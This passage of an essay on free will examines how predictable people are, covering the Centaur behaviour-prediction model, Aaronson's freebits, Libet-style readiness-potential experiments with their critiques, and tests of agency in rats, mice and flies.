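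The researchers scored each prediction by −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to what the person actually did, so lower scores are better. Centaur averaged 0.44, psychologists' specialised models 0.56, and the original language model 0.58. These averages mean that Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64% (e^−0.44 ≈ 0.64), compared with 57% and 56% for the others.

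Centaur also predicted choices in some experiments it hadn't seen. Its training included a game in which players choose spaceships to search for treasure, and the researchers tested it on a version with magic carpets. Each choice was between two options, so random guessing would assign a 50% probability to the one the player picked. Centaur typically assigned it 60%, and the specialised model 54%. Centaur's result is clearly better than chance, but far below the accuracy Alice would need to worry Bob.

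The dispute that followed was mostly about whether Centaur is a model of the mind. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critique, accepts that Centaur made better predictions than existing models in 159 of the 160 experiments. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanisms of thought and could be fitted to any behaviour, human or not. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues tested Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times and found them considerably different from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

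Binz told the journalist Zimmer (2025) that Centaur must have captured something important about human thinking, because it predicts human players better than artificial ones. In a set of economic games, it correctly predicted people's choices 64% of the time and an artificial player's choices 35% of the time. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a model trained on human data should predict humans better.

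*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tested Centaur on four of its best tasks after either deleting the instructions or replacing them with an instruction to always answer "J". Centaur's predictions became worse, but they still beat those of the specialised models on all four tasks. The researchers conclude that Centaur relies on superficial cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat or alternate answers.

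Aaronson's key-pressing program relied on that same cue, and any cue will do for his question if the predictions come true. Ignoring the instruction was also correct in Centaur's case, because the participants had never received it and their earlier answers showed that they weren't following it. But a machine that predicted Bob's whole life would have to understand instructions, since he behaves differently when his boss asks him to.

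A model without a theory may still help researchers develop one. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes how researchers have refined simple, interpretable models of a task until these models predict nearly as well as Centaur.

None of this reveals how predictable people could become. Centaur has never examined anyone's brain, and its errors may shrink with more data.

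### Why randomness isn't enough

Even if predictors reached a limit that no technology could overcome, whatever remained unpredictable might be like coin tosses, which Aaronson would not call freedom. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom will decay, but physicists can calculate the exact probabilities. He imagines a robot that gets its random numbers from radioactive decay. If an engineer replaced the atoms with a program that generates random-looking numbers, it would be odd to say that she had taken away the robot's free will.

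Aaronson thinks an event can be undetermined without being random in the technical sense, because a random event must follow some probability distribution. Critics who call free will incoherent overlook this possibility, in his view, when they assume that any undetermined event must be random. Economists use the term "Knightian uncertainty", after Frank Knight, for uncertainty that nobody can reliably express in probabilities. For example, people don't agree on the chance that humans will make contact with extraterrestrials within 500 years, whereas nearly everyone would give a 50% chance that the last digit of the Dow Jones average will be even three weeks from now.

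Programmers treat uncertainty about what a user will type differently from uncertainty about a random number. A bug that appears only when a random-number generator returns 3456 will rarely matter, but one that appears only when the user types 3456 is much more serious, because that may be the one number the user cares about.

The unpredictability that Aaronson tends to see as necessary for free will is the Knightian kind.

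### The no-cloning theorem and freebits

Aaronson argues that Knightian uncertainty could exist even if everything obeys physical laws, because the laws describe how the world changes from a starting state but not what that state was. Quantum physics limits how precisely an observer can measure the relevant details, whereas classical physics in principle does not.

A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a blend of 0 and 1, written α(0) + β(1). The polarisation of a photon, a particle of light, is an example. A measurement yields a single 0 or 1 and destroys the blend, so it reveals very little about α and β. An observer who could copy the qubit first could measure thousands of copies and work out both numbers. The no-cloning theorem rules this out. Quantum processes are linear, which means that a blend going in produces the same blend of results coming out. A machine that turned 0 into 00 and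 1 into 11 would therefore turn the blend into

α(00) + β(11)

whereas two true copies would be

α²(00) + αβ(01) + αβ(10) + β²(11)

These are the same only if α or β is zero, in which case there was no blend to copy.

If one of Bob's decisions depends on a qubit in an unknown state, Alice can't copy the qubit, and she can't measure it without disturbing it. But she may not need to do either if the qubit is a photon from a laser in the next room, because she can study the laser and calculate the probabilities from that. Aaronson therefore needs what he calls freebits, which are qubits that no one can trace to a source of this kind because their history leads back to the beginning of the universe without passing through anything large enough to measure without disturbing it.

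A freebit could affect a decision if the brain amplified it. For example, a photon might nudge a few molecules next to a channel in the wall of a neuron. The channel opens, the neuron fires, others follow, and Bob takes the job in the other city.

The best-known candidates are the photons of the cosmic microwave background, many of which have travelled undisturbed since about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. Aaronson sees two problems with them. An observer might be able to study their source, the hot early universe, just as one could study the laser. And a person shielded from this radiation in a deep mine would presumably lose their freedom while there. Aaronson says he remains sceptical of the whole picture, and offers it as the only one he can think of that fits current physics.

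### What would refute the picture

Aaronson lists several discoveries that would refute the freebit picture:

- Psychologists learn to predict people as accurately as astronomers predict comets.
- Physicists find a simple description of the state in which the universe began, and can calculate our own future from it.
- Microscopic events take far too long to influence a decision. Ten seconds would be acceptable, but a year would not.
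- These events also leave many other traces outside the brain, which a machine could read without touching Bob.
- Every quantum state that matters to a decision has a source that an observer could have measured in advance.

Aaronson admits that the first two make for unsatisfying predictions, because the picture then predicts only that scientists will never completely solve certain problems. The others are better, since biologists and physicists can study how brains amplify small disturbances regardless of their views on free will. But a determined believer could always claim that freebits work over longer periods than anyone has tested. Aaronson compares this to physicists who keep hoping to find new particles at the next higher energy, and says such ideas are falsifiable only "in degrees".

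In the discussion of *Quotes and Notes on Scott Aaronson's "The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine"*, shminux asked how an experiment could show that uncertainty is Knightian. Aaronson replied that he knew of no way to prove it, even in principle, because someone can always say that a better theory would supply the probabilities. Ruling it out is easier, though a scientist would still need a model that gives a probability for any event, repeated tests showing that those probabilities are calibrated, and evidence that the remaining uncertainty comes from quantum events. Physicists have done this for many complicated systems of particles, but not for anything like a brain.

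### Whether uncertainty is in the world

Yudkowsky objected in the same discussion that uncertainty belongs to the observer. If he gives a 20% chance that 103,993 is prime, that describes his state of mind, since the number either is prime or isn't. He feels Knightian uncertainty when he estimates how soon advanced AI will arrive and gets a different answer each time. He regards this as confusion about one's own probabilities, and says that treating it as a special ingredient of physics that helps brains think is the kind of idea that basically never turns out to be correct.

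Aaronson answered that quantum mechanics often leaves no sharp line between the world and our knowledge of it, and that he doesn't much care which of the two this uncertainty belongs to. If a bear were chasing him, he would want to know what it was going to do, not whether aggression was an attribute of the bear or of his understanding of it. Likewise, he wants to know whether any physically possible observer could learn enough to predict Bob.

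This deals with the objection that uncertainty is only in the mind. Yudkowsky doesn't know whether 103,993 is prime, but he can check. If the laws of physics prevent every observer from checking something, that limit is a fact about the world.

A related objection is that Alice could assign equal probabilities to whatever she can't measure. Aaronson replies with the example of a man on Jon Stewart's television show who reasoned that the Large Hadron Collider had a 50% chance of destroying the earth, because it either would or wouldn't. Alice can always name a number in this way, but the test requires numbers that turn out to be right and that equally rational people would not dispute.

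Yudkowsky also complains that a mysterious ingredient explains nothing about how people decide. This is harder to answer, since Aaronson himself says that freebits need not play any part in explaining how the brain is organised.

### Bell's theorem as a precedent

As a teenager, Aaronson would have thought it equally impossible to prove that an event is truly random. Bell's theorem changed his mind. In the game that illustrates the theorem, Alice and Bob win if their answers match, unless both receive a 1, in which case their answers must differ.

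No plan made in advance wins more than 75% of the time. Such a plan fixes both players' answers to each bit. To win whenever Alice receives a 0, her answer must match both of Bob's possible answers, so his two answers must be the same. To win whenever she receives a 1, her answer must match one of Bob's and differ from the other, so his two answers must be different. His answers can't be both the same and different, so every plan loses on at least one of the four equally likely combinations of bits. Entangled particles exceed this limit, so their results can't come from a plan they carried with them.

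This conclusion assumes that the plan is independent of the questions. If the players knew in advance that both would receive a 1, they could agree that Alice answers 0 and Bob answers 1, and they would never lose. In the laboratory, the questions are the measurement settings, the choices of what to measure on each particle. Physicists have to assume that whatever fixes the particles' behaviour is unconnected to whatever fixes the settings, and that no signal travels faster than light.

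The physicist Gerard 't Hooft rejects the independence assumption. In his view, known as superdeterminism, the particles and the settings share a history that coordinates them. Nobody can refute this, but the same reasoning could undermine randomised experiments in general. A drug company could dismiss any unfavourable trial by saying that the coin tosses that assigned patients to the drug were secretly coordinated with who was going to get worse.

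In 2006 the mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen presented a version of Bell's result as the "Free Will Theorem". If experimenters choose their settings freely, and nothing travels faster than light, then the particles' responses are free in the same sense, meaning that the past doesn't fix them. The theorem assumes that the experimenters are free rather than proving it. Aaronson points out that dice-throwing machines could choose the settings, and he would prefer the name "freshly-generated randomness theorem".

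Bell set a limit of 75% that particles could be observed to exceed. Nobody has yet found a similar limit that only Knightian uncertainty could break, and Aaronson says only that some future theory might require one.

### Lloyd's test

Seth Lloyd, who works on quantum computing at MIT, agrees that randomness adds no freedom, but he looks for unpredictability in computation instead of physics. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, argues that a decision-maker can't in general know what it will decide until it has gone through the process of deciding, even if that process is deterministic.

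His proof adapts one of Turing's. If a program could predict every decision-maker's yes-or-no answers faster than the decision-makers could produce them, someone could build a decision-maker that uses the program to predict its own answer and then gives the opposite one. The prediction would be wrong, so no such program can exist. Any method that works for all decision-makers must sometimes take longer than they do.

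Lloyd turns this into a test that a person or machine gives itself:

1. Do I take in information, process it and issue decisions?
2. Do I decide by a process that a computer could simulate in principle?
3. Can I model my own behaviour and that of other decision-makers, at least partly?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

Lloyd thinks that anything that can truthfully answer yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth probably believes that it has free will. A thermostat fails the test because it has no model of itself. A phone's operating system might pass. It decides which programs run, sets aside memory for them and for itself, and can simulate other computers if it has enough memory. It also has to run its procedures to find out what they will decide. Lloyd adds that it need not be conscious to pass.

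The test is only about whether something believes it is free. A phone probably doesn't believe anything, and the four answers don't help settle whether it does. Lloyd also says that anyone who answers yes to all four questions is lying, but his proof doesn't show that. It shows only that some decisions are unpredictable, and most people can predict that they won't jump off a roof tonight. Psychologists could at least check his idea in people by testing whether those who predict their own choices more accurately feel less free.

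The proof also does not rule out Alice predicting Bob's choices. *Free agency and determinism* (2021), which restates Lloyd's argument, notes that once decisions have a time limit, a program can compute them all, though it may need longer than the decision-makers take. Aaronson makes the same point about people, saying that Alice needs only a little more computing power than Bob. He therefore looks for a limit on what she can find out about Bob rather than on what she can calculate.

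### Prediction and control

Lloyd gives an example of how someone else can foresee a choice. For years he and his wife had lunch at Josie's, a restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, but his wife always knew he would order the half plate of chile rellenos.

She predicted that he would order the chile, but she didn't make him order it. Many compatibilists would say that her predictions don't threaten his free will, because predicting a choice is different from controlling it. If the chile had made him ill the week before, he would have ordered something else, and she would have changed her prediction. If a hypnotist had fixed his order, he would have asked for the chile even after it made him ill. Most of the students who read about Jill and the brain scanner also distinguished prediction from control.

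Unpredictability also doesn't give anyone control. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion said that a random outcome doesn't seem to be up to him, and that it would be no more up to him if nobody could know the probabilities. Aaronson describes a similar problem, which he considers the most serious one for freebits. In his example, a deterministic AI system converses as well as a person and uses the movements of a gerbil in a box to choose between equally good options. If the gerbil's movements are unpredictable in the Knightian sense, the system counts as free under the freebit view, but only while it is connected to the box.

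He replies that one can unplug the gerbil and leave the program intact, while it may be impossible to separate the unpredictable part of a brain from the part that thinks. That may be true, and neuroscientists could investigate it. But it would show only that the unpredictable part of a brain is harder to remove than the gerbil. It wouldn't explain how an unpredictable nudge gives Bob more control over what he does.

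Aaronson also cares about prediction because of what it implies about identity. If a machine responded to every situation exactly as Bob would, it would be a second Bob as far as anyone could observe, and Aaronson thinks this raises awkward questions about which one is real. But these questions are separate from free will, because the first Bob might be in full control of his actions even if there were two of him.

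The machine could threaten Bob's control in a more practical way. Given what Bob was about to see and hear, it would calculate the probability of each thing he might do. Alice could use it to test a thousand ways of asking him for money, then choose one that almost always works. Bob would pay for reasons that seemed good to him, without anyone having threatened him or touched his brain. Compatibilists who say that prediction isn't control would still have to decide whether Bob or Alice was in control when he paid.

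## Brain experiments on when a decision is made

Centaur predicts people's behaviour from their past behaviour, but neuroscientists can also look for signs of a choice in the brain before the person reports making it. Their best-known experiments try to test free will by comparing the timing of conscious decisions and brain activity. If conscious decisions start people's actions, they should come no later than the brain activity that leads to the movement. Libet, the physiologist who first tested this prediction, attributed it to the "traditional view of conscious will" (Libet, 1999).

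### Libet's clock

In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered the readiness potential, a slow build-up of negative voltage on the scalp that begins up to a second or more before people move at a time of their own choosing. Benjamin Libet wondered whether people become aware of their intention that early. *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983) reports an experiment on six students, one of whom gave hardly any usable brain recordings.

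Each student watched a spot of light that moved around a dial like the second hand of a clock, completing each turn in 2.56 seconds. After the first full turn, the student flicked the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever he or she felt like it, without planning ahead. The student then reported where the spot had been when the urge to move first appeared. Electrodes on the forearm recorded when the muscle became active, and electrodes on the scalp recorded the voltage. The recording from a single movement is too noisy to show the readiness potential clearly, so the researchers aligned 40 recordings on the moment the muscle became active and averaged them.

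| Event | Average time before the muscle became active |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential starts (series with some planning ahead) | 1,025 ms |
| Readiness potential starts (most series without planning) | 535 ms |
| Student feels the urge to move, by his or her own report | 204 ms |
| Student is aware of actually moving, by his or her own report | 86 ms |

The readiness potential began before the average reported urge in all 37 series. In most of the series without planning, the gap was about 350 ms. To test how accurately students could use the clock, the researchers gave them weak pulses on the hand at random moments. On average, students placed the pulse 47 ms too early. Correcting the reported time of the urge by the same amount moves it closer to the movement and widens the gap.

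Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain "decides" to start the movement, or at least to prepare it, before the person is aware of any decision.

### From timing to free will

In a later paper, Haggard and Libet wrote that if the conscious intention came after the start of the readiness potential, "conscious free will cannot exist". The argument needs several premises:

1. The readiness potential starts before people become aware of an urge to move.
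2. People can report the time of that awareness accurately enough to show this.
3. When the readiness potential starts, the brain has already decided to move.
4. If the brain has already decided, the conscious intention doesn't cause the movement.
5. Free will requires that conscious intentions cause our actions.
6. What is true of flicking a wrist is true of the choices people care about.

Experiments can test most of these, but the fifth is about what "free will" means, and the fourth is partly philosophical. Haggard and Libet wrote as if a conscious intention had to be either a consequence of brain activity or its cause. It could be both, like a domino in the middle of a row, which is knocked over by the one before it and knocks over the next. Anyone who thinks conscious intentions are brain events will expect other brain events to come before them. The timing is a problem for this view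 only if the earlier events determine the action and the intention has no effect on it.

### Reading a choice in advance

Libet's students chose only when to move. In 2008 Chun Siong Soon and colleagues let people choose both when to press a button and whether to press the left or the right one. Participants watched a stream of letters instead of a clock and reported which letter was on the screen when they decided. A scanner recorded their brain activity by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* reports that a program correctly identified the chosen button from the scans 55 to 60% of the time, using activity from up to seven seconds before the reported decision. The same group repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner (Bode, He and colleagues, 2011, *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of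 Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*), focusing on an area at the very front of the brain where the first signs of the choice had appeared.

With two buttons, guessing gives 50%, so 60% is only slightly better. Suppose the brain had settled the choice seven seconds early in a fifth of the trials, and the program always detected this. If it could only guess in the other trials, it would be right 60% of the time (20% plus half of 80%), although four out of five choices were still open. Alternatively, the brain might have slightly favored one button in every trial, in a way the person could easily overcome. Aaronson's key-pressing program did better without a scanner, using only people's habits, and a scan might pick up traces of similar habits.

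Defenders can reply that the scanner measures blocks of tissue containing huge numbers of neurons, so a decision could be complete and still be hard to read. This is a good reason not to treat 60% as a limit, but it isn't evidence that the decision was complete.

In 2011, Itzhak Fried and colleagues recorded from single neurons in patients who already had electrodes in their brains for epilepsy treatment. The patients pressed a button at will while watching Libet's clock. Using 256 neurons from an area involved in starting movements, a program could detect a coming urge with over 80% accuracy 700 ms before the patient reported it. Chance was again 50%, because the program had to distinguish activity shortly before the urge from activity earlier in the same trial. *Selection and inhibition mechanisms for human voluntary action decisions* adds that when patients chose which hand to use, neurons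 on the side of the brain opposite that hand increased their firing more. The build-up therefore contained some information about what the patient would do, as well as when.

### Cancelling a movement

Even an accurate forecast of a movement doesn't show that the person is committed to making it. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes a game that Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues used to test commitment in 2016. Players could press a button with the foot whenever they liked while a light was green. A program turned the light red when it detected a readiness potential, and players lost points if they pressed after that. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* reports that players could still cancel the movement if the light changed more than about 200 ms before the movement would have begun.

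This refutes the idea that the readiness potential leads inevitably to movement. But it doesn't quite refute the third premise, because people often cancel decisions they have already made, as when a woman decides to go out to dinner and later calls off the reservation.

Libet and colleagues suggested that a conscious "veto" might leave some room for control, since the urge came 150 to 200 ms before the movement and their students sometimes felt an urge and let it pass. A meta-analysis of later experiments puts the average reported urge 122 ms before movement, which is after the game's 200 ms point of no return. This comparison somewhat understates the time available for a veto, because players needed part of the 200 ms to see and recognise the red light, which someone who stops herself doesn't have to do. An earlier experiment put the point of no return at 130 ms, according to *Probing for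 Intentions*.

A more serious problem for the veto is that earlier brain activity may predict it too. In *There Is No Free Won't*, Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013) let people choose whether to respond quickly to a signal or to hold back briefly. Brain activity just before the signal predicted which they would do. If earlier brain activity shows that a decision to move isn't free, then it shows the same about a decision not to move, so Libet couldn't consistently exempt the veto.

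### Averaging backwards from the movement

The most damaging criticism of the third premise is that the readiness potential may be partly a product of how researchers calculate it. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that in Libet's task the brain waits for random fluctuations in its own activity to cross a threshold. In each short time step Δt, the activity x changes by

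Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here, I is a steady push that comes from the instruction to move at some point, k is the rate at which activity leaks away, ξ is a random number and c sets the size of the fluctuations. If I is 0.1 and k is 0.5, for example, the push and the leak balance when x is 0.2. If the threshold is 0.3, activity hovers below it, and the movement starts only when a run of random upward changes carries activity across.

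A gambling example shows why this produces a readiness potential. Gamblers bet a dollar on each toss of a fair coin and go home when they are $20 ahead. If their records are lined up at the moment they leave and averaged backwards, their winnings rise steadily towards $20. But ten tosses before the end, nothing had settled that they were about to leave. Other gamblers were just as far ahead at some point and then lost the money again, but the average leaves out those stretches because it includes only the ones that ended at $20. Libet's averages likewise include only stretches of brain activity that ended in a movement.

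Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's experiment and fitted the model's parameters to how long people waited before moving. With the same parameters, the model also closely reproduced the shape of the early readiness potential (r² = 0.96). On this account, the brain decides to move only about 150 ms before the movement, close to when participants reported feeling the urge to move (152 ms before).

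The researchers also tested a new prediction of the model. If activity fluctuates all the time, people should respond fastest to an unexpected signal when the activity already happens to be near the threshold. To test this, they interrupted participants with a click at random moments and had them press the button as soon as they heard it. As predicted, the voltage well before the click was already more negative for the fastest third of responses than for the slowest third. Participants couldn't have been preparing for a click they had no way to foresee, and the researchers excluded the few trials in which people said they had been about to move anyway.

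The same selection can skew the results of a program that predicts choices. *Predict or classify* describes a simulation of random decisions between two equal options, in which early activity could not predict the outcome. When the researchers lined up the trials on the moment of decision, a standard program still classified early activity correctly more often than chance. Schurger and colleagues raise a similar concern about the single-neuron study, which also used only stretches that ended in a movement.

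Libet and colleagues had considered such a random process in 1983. They argued that something would still have to change when the readiness potential began, to push the fluctuations towards the threshold, so the brain would still be starting the act before the person knew. The gamblers are a counterexample, because their coin was fair throughout and nothing changed when the average began to rise.

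Defenders reply more convincingly that the readiness potential may contain more than noise. Schurger and colleagues say they have shown only that random fluctuations could explain it. In *The readiness potential reflects detailed prediction of action outcome*, Gärtner, Dercksen and colleagues (2025) had 36 people press a button at their own pace under three conditions, and concluded that the potential partly reflects the outcome people expect from the press. Pure noise would not depend on that expectation. Even if noise determines when people move, they aren't aware of it. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* argues that one finding survives the criticisms, namely that intentional acts have unconscious antecedents. This is right, but much weaker than the claim that the brain has already decided.

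### Doubts about the clock

The first premise has held up fairly well. *A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments* (Braun, Wessler and Friese, 2021) combined 43 studies with 804 participants. On average, the brain activity began 479 ms before the reported intention, a larger gap than Libet found. The researchers expect the gap in a new study to fall between 116 and 842 ms, so the brain activity should nearly always come first. But only six of the studies measured this gap, although thousands of publications cite Libet's result.

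The results also depend on how the researcher determines when the readiness potential starts. *Lost in time* (2015), a replication, reports that one method reversed the order for one participant, placing the intention before the readiness potential. Braun and colleagues also describe an experiment by Judy Trevena and Jeff Miller in which the part of the signal specific to one hand began after the reported intention. This suggests that the brain may start preparing a particular movement only after the person is aware of deciding.

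The second premise is harder to defend. Libet's students said they were aware of moving 86 ms before their muscles became active, so they either misread the clock or were reporting something other than the movement. In two later experiments that Braun and colleagues discuss, people's answers depended on what they had already practised. Those who first reported when they moved, and only later when they intended to, gave roughly Libet's pattern. Those who reported their intentions first gave about the same time for the intention as for the movement. People may not notice a separate urge until an experimenter has taught them to look for one.

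Libet's own theory of perception raises another problem for the clock method. *Decoding time from space*, a 2026 review of the method, explains that he thought people become aware of a touch about half a second after the brain detects it, but experience it as happening when they were touched. If people do the same with urges, the time they read off the clock is when the urge seemed to occur, which may be earlier than when they became aware of it. *Spatial Distance and Temporal Attentional Focus Modulate Voluntary Action Preparation and Awareness*, also from 2026, reports that where people direct their attention affects both the brain's preparation for action and the time they give.

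Libet's defenders can reply that the known errors are too small to explain the 350 ms gap. The students misplaced the pulse on the hand by about 50 ms, and the order in which they made the two kinds of report changed the reported time of the urge by about the same amount. If people become aware of an intention only as they move, the gap is even larger. This is a good defence of the order of events, but it doesn't support the idea that the clock measures a moment of decision, because there may be no such moment for people to notice.

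Researchers can instead interrupt people at random and ask whether they are preparing to move. A 2025 study, also called *Probing for intentions*, concludes that the early readiness potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move. This fits Libet's view that the early activity is unconscious, but it fits Schurger's view equally well, since people have no reason to notice random fluctuations that usually don't lead to movement.

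### Choices that matter

Nobody has a reason to flick a wrist now rather than a second later. Libet and his colleagues thought this made the movement an ideal example of a free act, because nothing outside the student determined it. They also said their results didn't rule out conscious control of acts that people deliberate about, which critics think are the acts that matter for free will.

In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) compared the two kinds of choice directly. They analysed data from 18 people, who saw 360 pairs of charities and pressed a key to choose one from each pair. In half the trials, the choice determined which charity would get a chance of receiving $1,000. In the other half, both charities had the same chance of receiving $500 whichever key the person pressed. When the choice mattered, people took more than twice as long and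 followed their earlier ratings of the charities 91% of the time, compared with 52% when it didn't.

The researchers found a clear readiness potential before the choices that made no difference, but no reliable one before the choices that did. People made the same movements in both cases, so a general sign of the brain deciding or preparing to move should have appeared in both. Maoz and colleagues suggest that random fluctuations settle arbitrary choices, as in Schurger's model, while a different process compares the options when something is at stake. They don't claim that this process is conscious, and they expect it to have its own precursors in the brain, because a decision without any would require a mind separate from the brain.

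Later work has not confirmed the difference. In *A multi-measurement study of the relation between deliberation and volition* (2025), Pech, Caspar and colleagues, including Maoz, had 50 people choose between options by squeezing a handgrip, sometimes for money and sometimes for nothing. The readiness potential was stronger before the choices for money, the opposite of the earlier result. The evidence was weak, since the data were only about two to four times as likely with a difference as without one. The participants also had to wait at least a second before responding, whereas Maoz's donors pressed a key as soon as they had decided.

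Pech and colleagues list three other studies that found no significant difference. In one, people tried to rescue a cartoon whale. In another, participants gave moral verdicts that they falsely believed courts would use in real trials. The third compared a 192-metre bungee jump with a one-metre jump, but had only two participants. None of the three used statistics that could show the potentials were the same.

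It would therefore be premature to say that important decisions have no readiness potential. If they do have one, Maoz and colleagues' explanation is harder to defend, because random fluctuations shouldn't decide whether someone jumps off a bridge. Defenders of the sixth premise would also gain some support. They can also cite *Voluntary action as problem-solving*, a 2025 brain-imaging study in which 26 people solved puzzles. Working out their own solutions activated some of the same brain areas as simple voluntary movements do. But two kinds of decision can use the same areas without having the same timing, and the experiments so far disagree too much for anyone to infer from a wrist flick how a person chooses a career.

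### Which kinds of free will the results touch

Libet made one claim about free will precise enough to be disproved, namely that the conscious urge to act comes before the readiness potential. He found that the urge came about a third of a second after the readiness potential began, and later experiments have mostly agreed. But he used a clock to time awareness and electrodes to time the decision, and researchers then had to check whether these methods measured what they were supposed to. The start of the readiness potential turned out to be a poor measure of when a decision is made. The remaining dispute is about whether free will requires the urge to come first.

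These experiments bear most directly on free will in the sense of conscious control. If the brain had settled everything by the time the readiness potential began, people would have no conscious control over when they flick a wrist. Schultze-Kraft's game shows that they keep some control until shortly before the movement. They may also have used conscious control much earlier. *The performance of mind*, a 2026 paper, argues that Libet's participants had consciously decided to move before any readiness potential began, and that only their awareness of the exact moment came late.

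The results have little bearing on free will in the sense of an uncoerced, informed choice. Maoz's donors usually chose the charity they had rated higher, so their reasons evidently affected the choice, regardless of their brain activity half a second earlier. The same evidence supports the conditional ability to do otherwise, since the donors would presumably have chosen the other charity if they had preferred it.

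An accuracy of 60% is very far from showing that people lack open options. Schurger's random fluctuations don't show that people have open options either. In his model, "random" means only that nothing steers the activity towards a movement at that moment, and a completely deterministic brain could produce such fluctuations.

Soon's result could still matter to Balaguer, who counts a torn decision as free only if nothing apart from the person's reasons tilts it much towards one option. An unconscious 60 to 40 tilt seven seconds beforehand would be evidence that a decision failed this condition, especially if the tilt lasted until the choice. But Soon's participants had no reasons to prefer either button, so they weren't torn in Balaguer's sense. A better test would scan people while they choose between two jobs they find equally attractive.

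Agent causation is the view that people start their decisions themselves. Any earlier brain activity that reliably produces a decision would be a problem for this view, but activity that only makes a decision more likely is compatible with it, because the person could still determine whether to make that decision.

Moral responsibility seems to depend least on these experiments. Suppose a man has planned a burglary for a week, and a random fluctuation determines the exact moment he climbs through the window. A court would not need him to explain why he moved then and not half a second later to hold him responsible.

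## Testing whether a system is an agent

Agency is the capacity to act towards goals. A burglar who plans a break-in for a week has it. Nearly every account of free will requires agency, because a person has to act in order to act freely. Researchers in several fields have found ways to test for agency without first deciding whether determinism is true.

Researchers don't all mean the same thing by "agent". *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) uses a 1995 distinction by the computer scientists Wooldridge and Jennings. In their weak sense, an agent operates on its own, perceives and responds to its surroundings in time, interacts with other agents and takes the initiative. In their stronger sense, it also has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and obligations. A program that books flights could easily be an agent in the weak sense. Technical papers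 now apply the label to many AI systems, whether or not those systems meet any deeper standard.

### Actions and habits in rats and mice

A rat that presses a lever for food may be pressing to get the food, or the sight of the lever may set off a habit. Watching the rat press isn't enough to tell which. Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), distinguished between the two explanations by making the food less attractive. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes their method. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then repeatedly gave some of the rats pellets followed by an injection that made them ill, until these rats ate fewer pellets. Other rats had the pellets and the illness at separate times.

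Back at the lever, the rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less than the others. The lever produced no pellets during this test, so the rats could not learn on the spot that pressing now brought something nasty. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever produced pellets and that the pellets were bad.

The effect disappears with enough practice. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) trained 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. Some had two days of practice on the final schedule and others had seven. Before each test, a mouse had 45 minutes to drink its fill of either the flavour it had been earning or, as a control for fullness, the other one. It then spent ten minutes with a lever that produced nothing.

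The mice with two days of practice pressed less just after having their fill of the flavour they worked for (p < 0.0001). For the mice with seven days of practice, the flavour made no detectable difference (p = 0.63).

The researchers also scored each mouse by the share of its presses that it made on the day its own flavour had lost its value. A mouse that pressed 20 times on that day and 60 times on the other would score 0.25. Pressing equally often on both days would give a score of 0.5, which indicates habit. If the two groups were of similar size, their average scores were about two standard deviations apart.

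Anyone comparing such scores has to check the formula. *Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility* subtracts the presses for the devalued food from the presses for the other food and divides by the total. With 20 presses for the devalued food and 60 for the other, this also gives 0.5, but here that score means the action depends strongly on its goal.

In a second test, Manusky and colleagues reversed what the lever did. A drink now came every 20 seconds without a press, but each press restarted the clock, so the mice could earn the most by not pressing. The mice with long practice pressed more than the others and earned fewer drinks. When the researchers suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, mice with long practice became sensitive to both changes again. This is good evidence that the tests detect a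 real difference in how the brain controls the action.

A rat that keeps pressing the lever fails the test, but it may still be pursuing a goal whose value it hasn't updated. In several experiments by Balleine and Dickinson, a single bout of illness reduced lever pressing only if the rats tasted the sugar again before the test. Rats that hadn't tasted it again apparently didn't know that they no longer liked it. In the 2005 experiments, rats had to perform two actions in a row, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Illness alone reduced the second action, the one closer to the reward, but the first declined only after the rats had tasted the sugar again.

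*A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* reports that researchers have repeatedly reproduced the effect of long practice in animals and humans. The human evidence is less secure than that suggests, since in 2018 de Wit and colleagues described five failed attempts to produce habits in people through long practice.

### Spontaneous behaviour in flies

Agents also do things that nobody has trained or prompted them to do. In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior* (2007), Maye, Hsieh, Sugihara and Brembs tethered fruit flies in featureless white surroundings and recorded their attempts to turn left or right. The surroundings stayed the same, so they could not explain when the flies turned.

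The flies' turns came in clusters separated by long gaps. This pattern would not be expected if random noise in the nervous system triggered the turns, much as radioactive atoms decay, because the wait for the next turn would then have nothing to do with how long ago the last one happened. The researchers concluded that the fly's brain generates the variation itself, through processes in which small differences grow quickly.

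The neurobiologist Björn Brembs (2011) built on such results in *Towards a Scientific Concept of Free Will as a Biological Trait*. He rejects the metaphysical concept of free will and proposes instead a biological trait that animals have to different degrees. A fly that always dodges the same way is easy to catch, and an animal that never tries anything new will miss food that others find. Animals also need to respond dependably to dependable signals, so the useful trait is a flexible mixture of variable and dependable behavior. Brembs doesn't think this trait requires consciousness.

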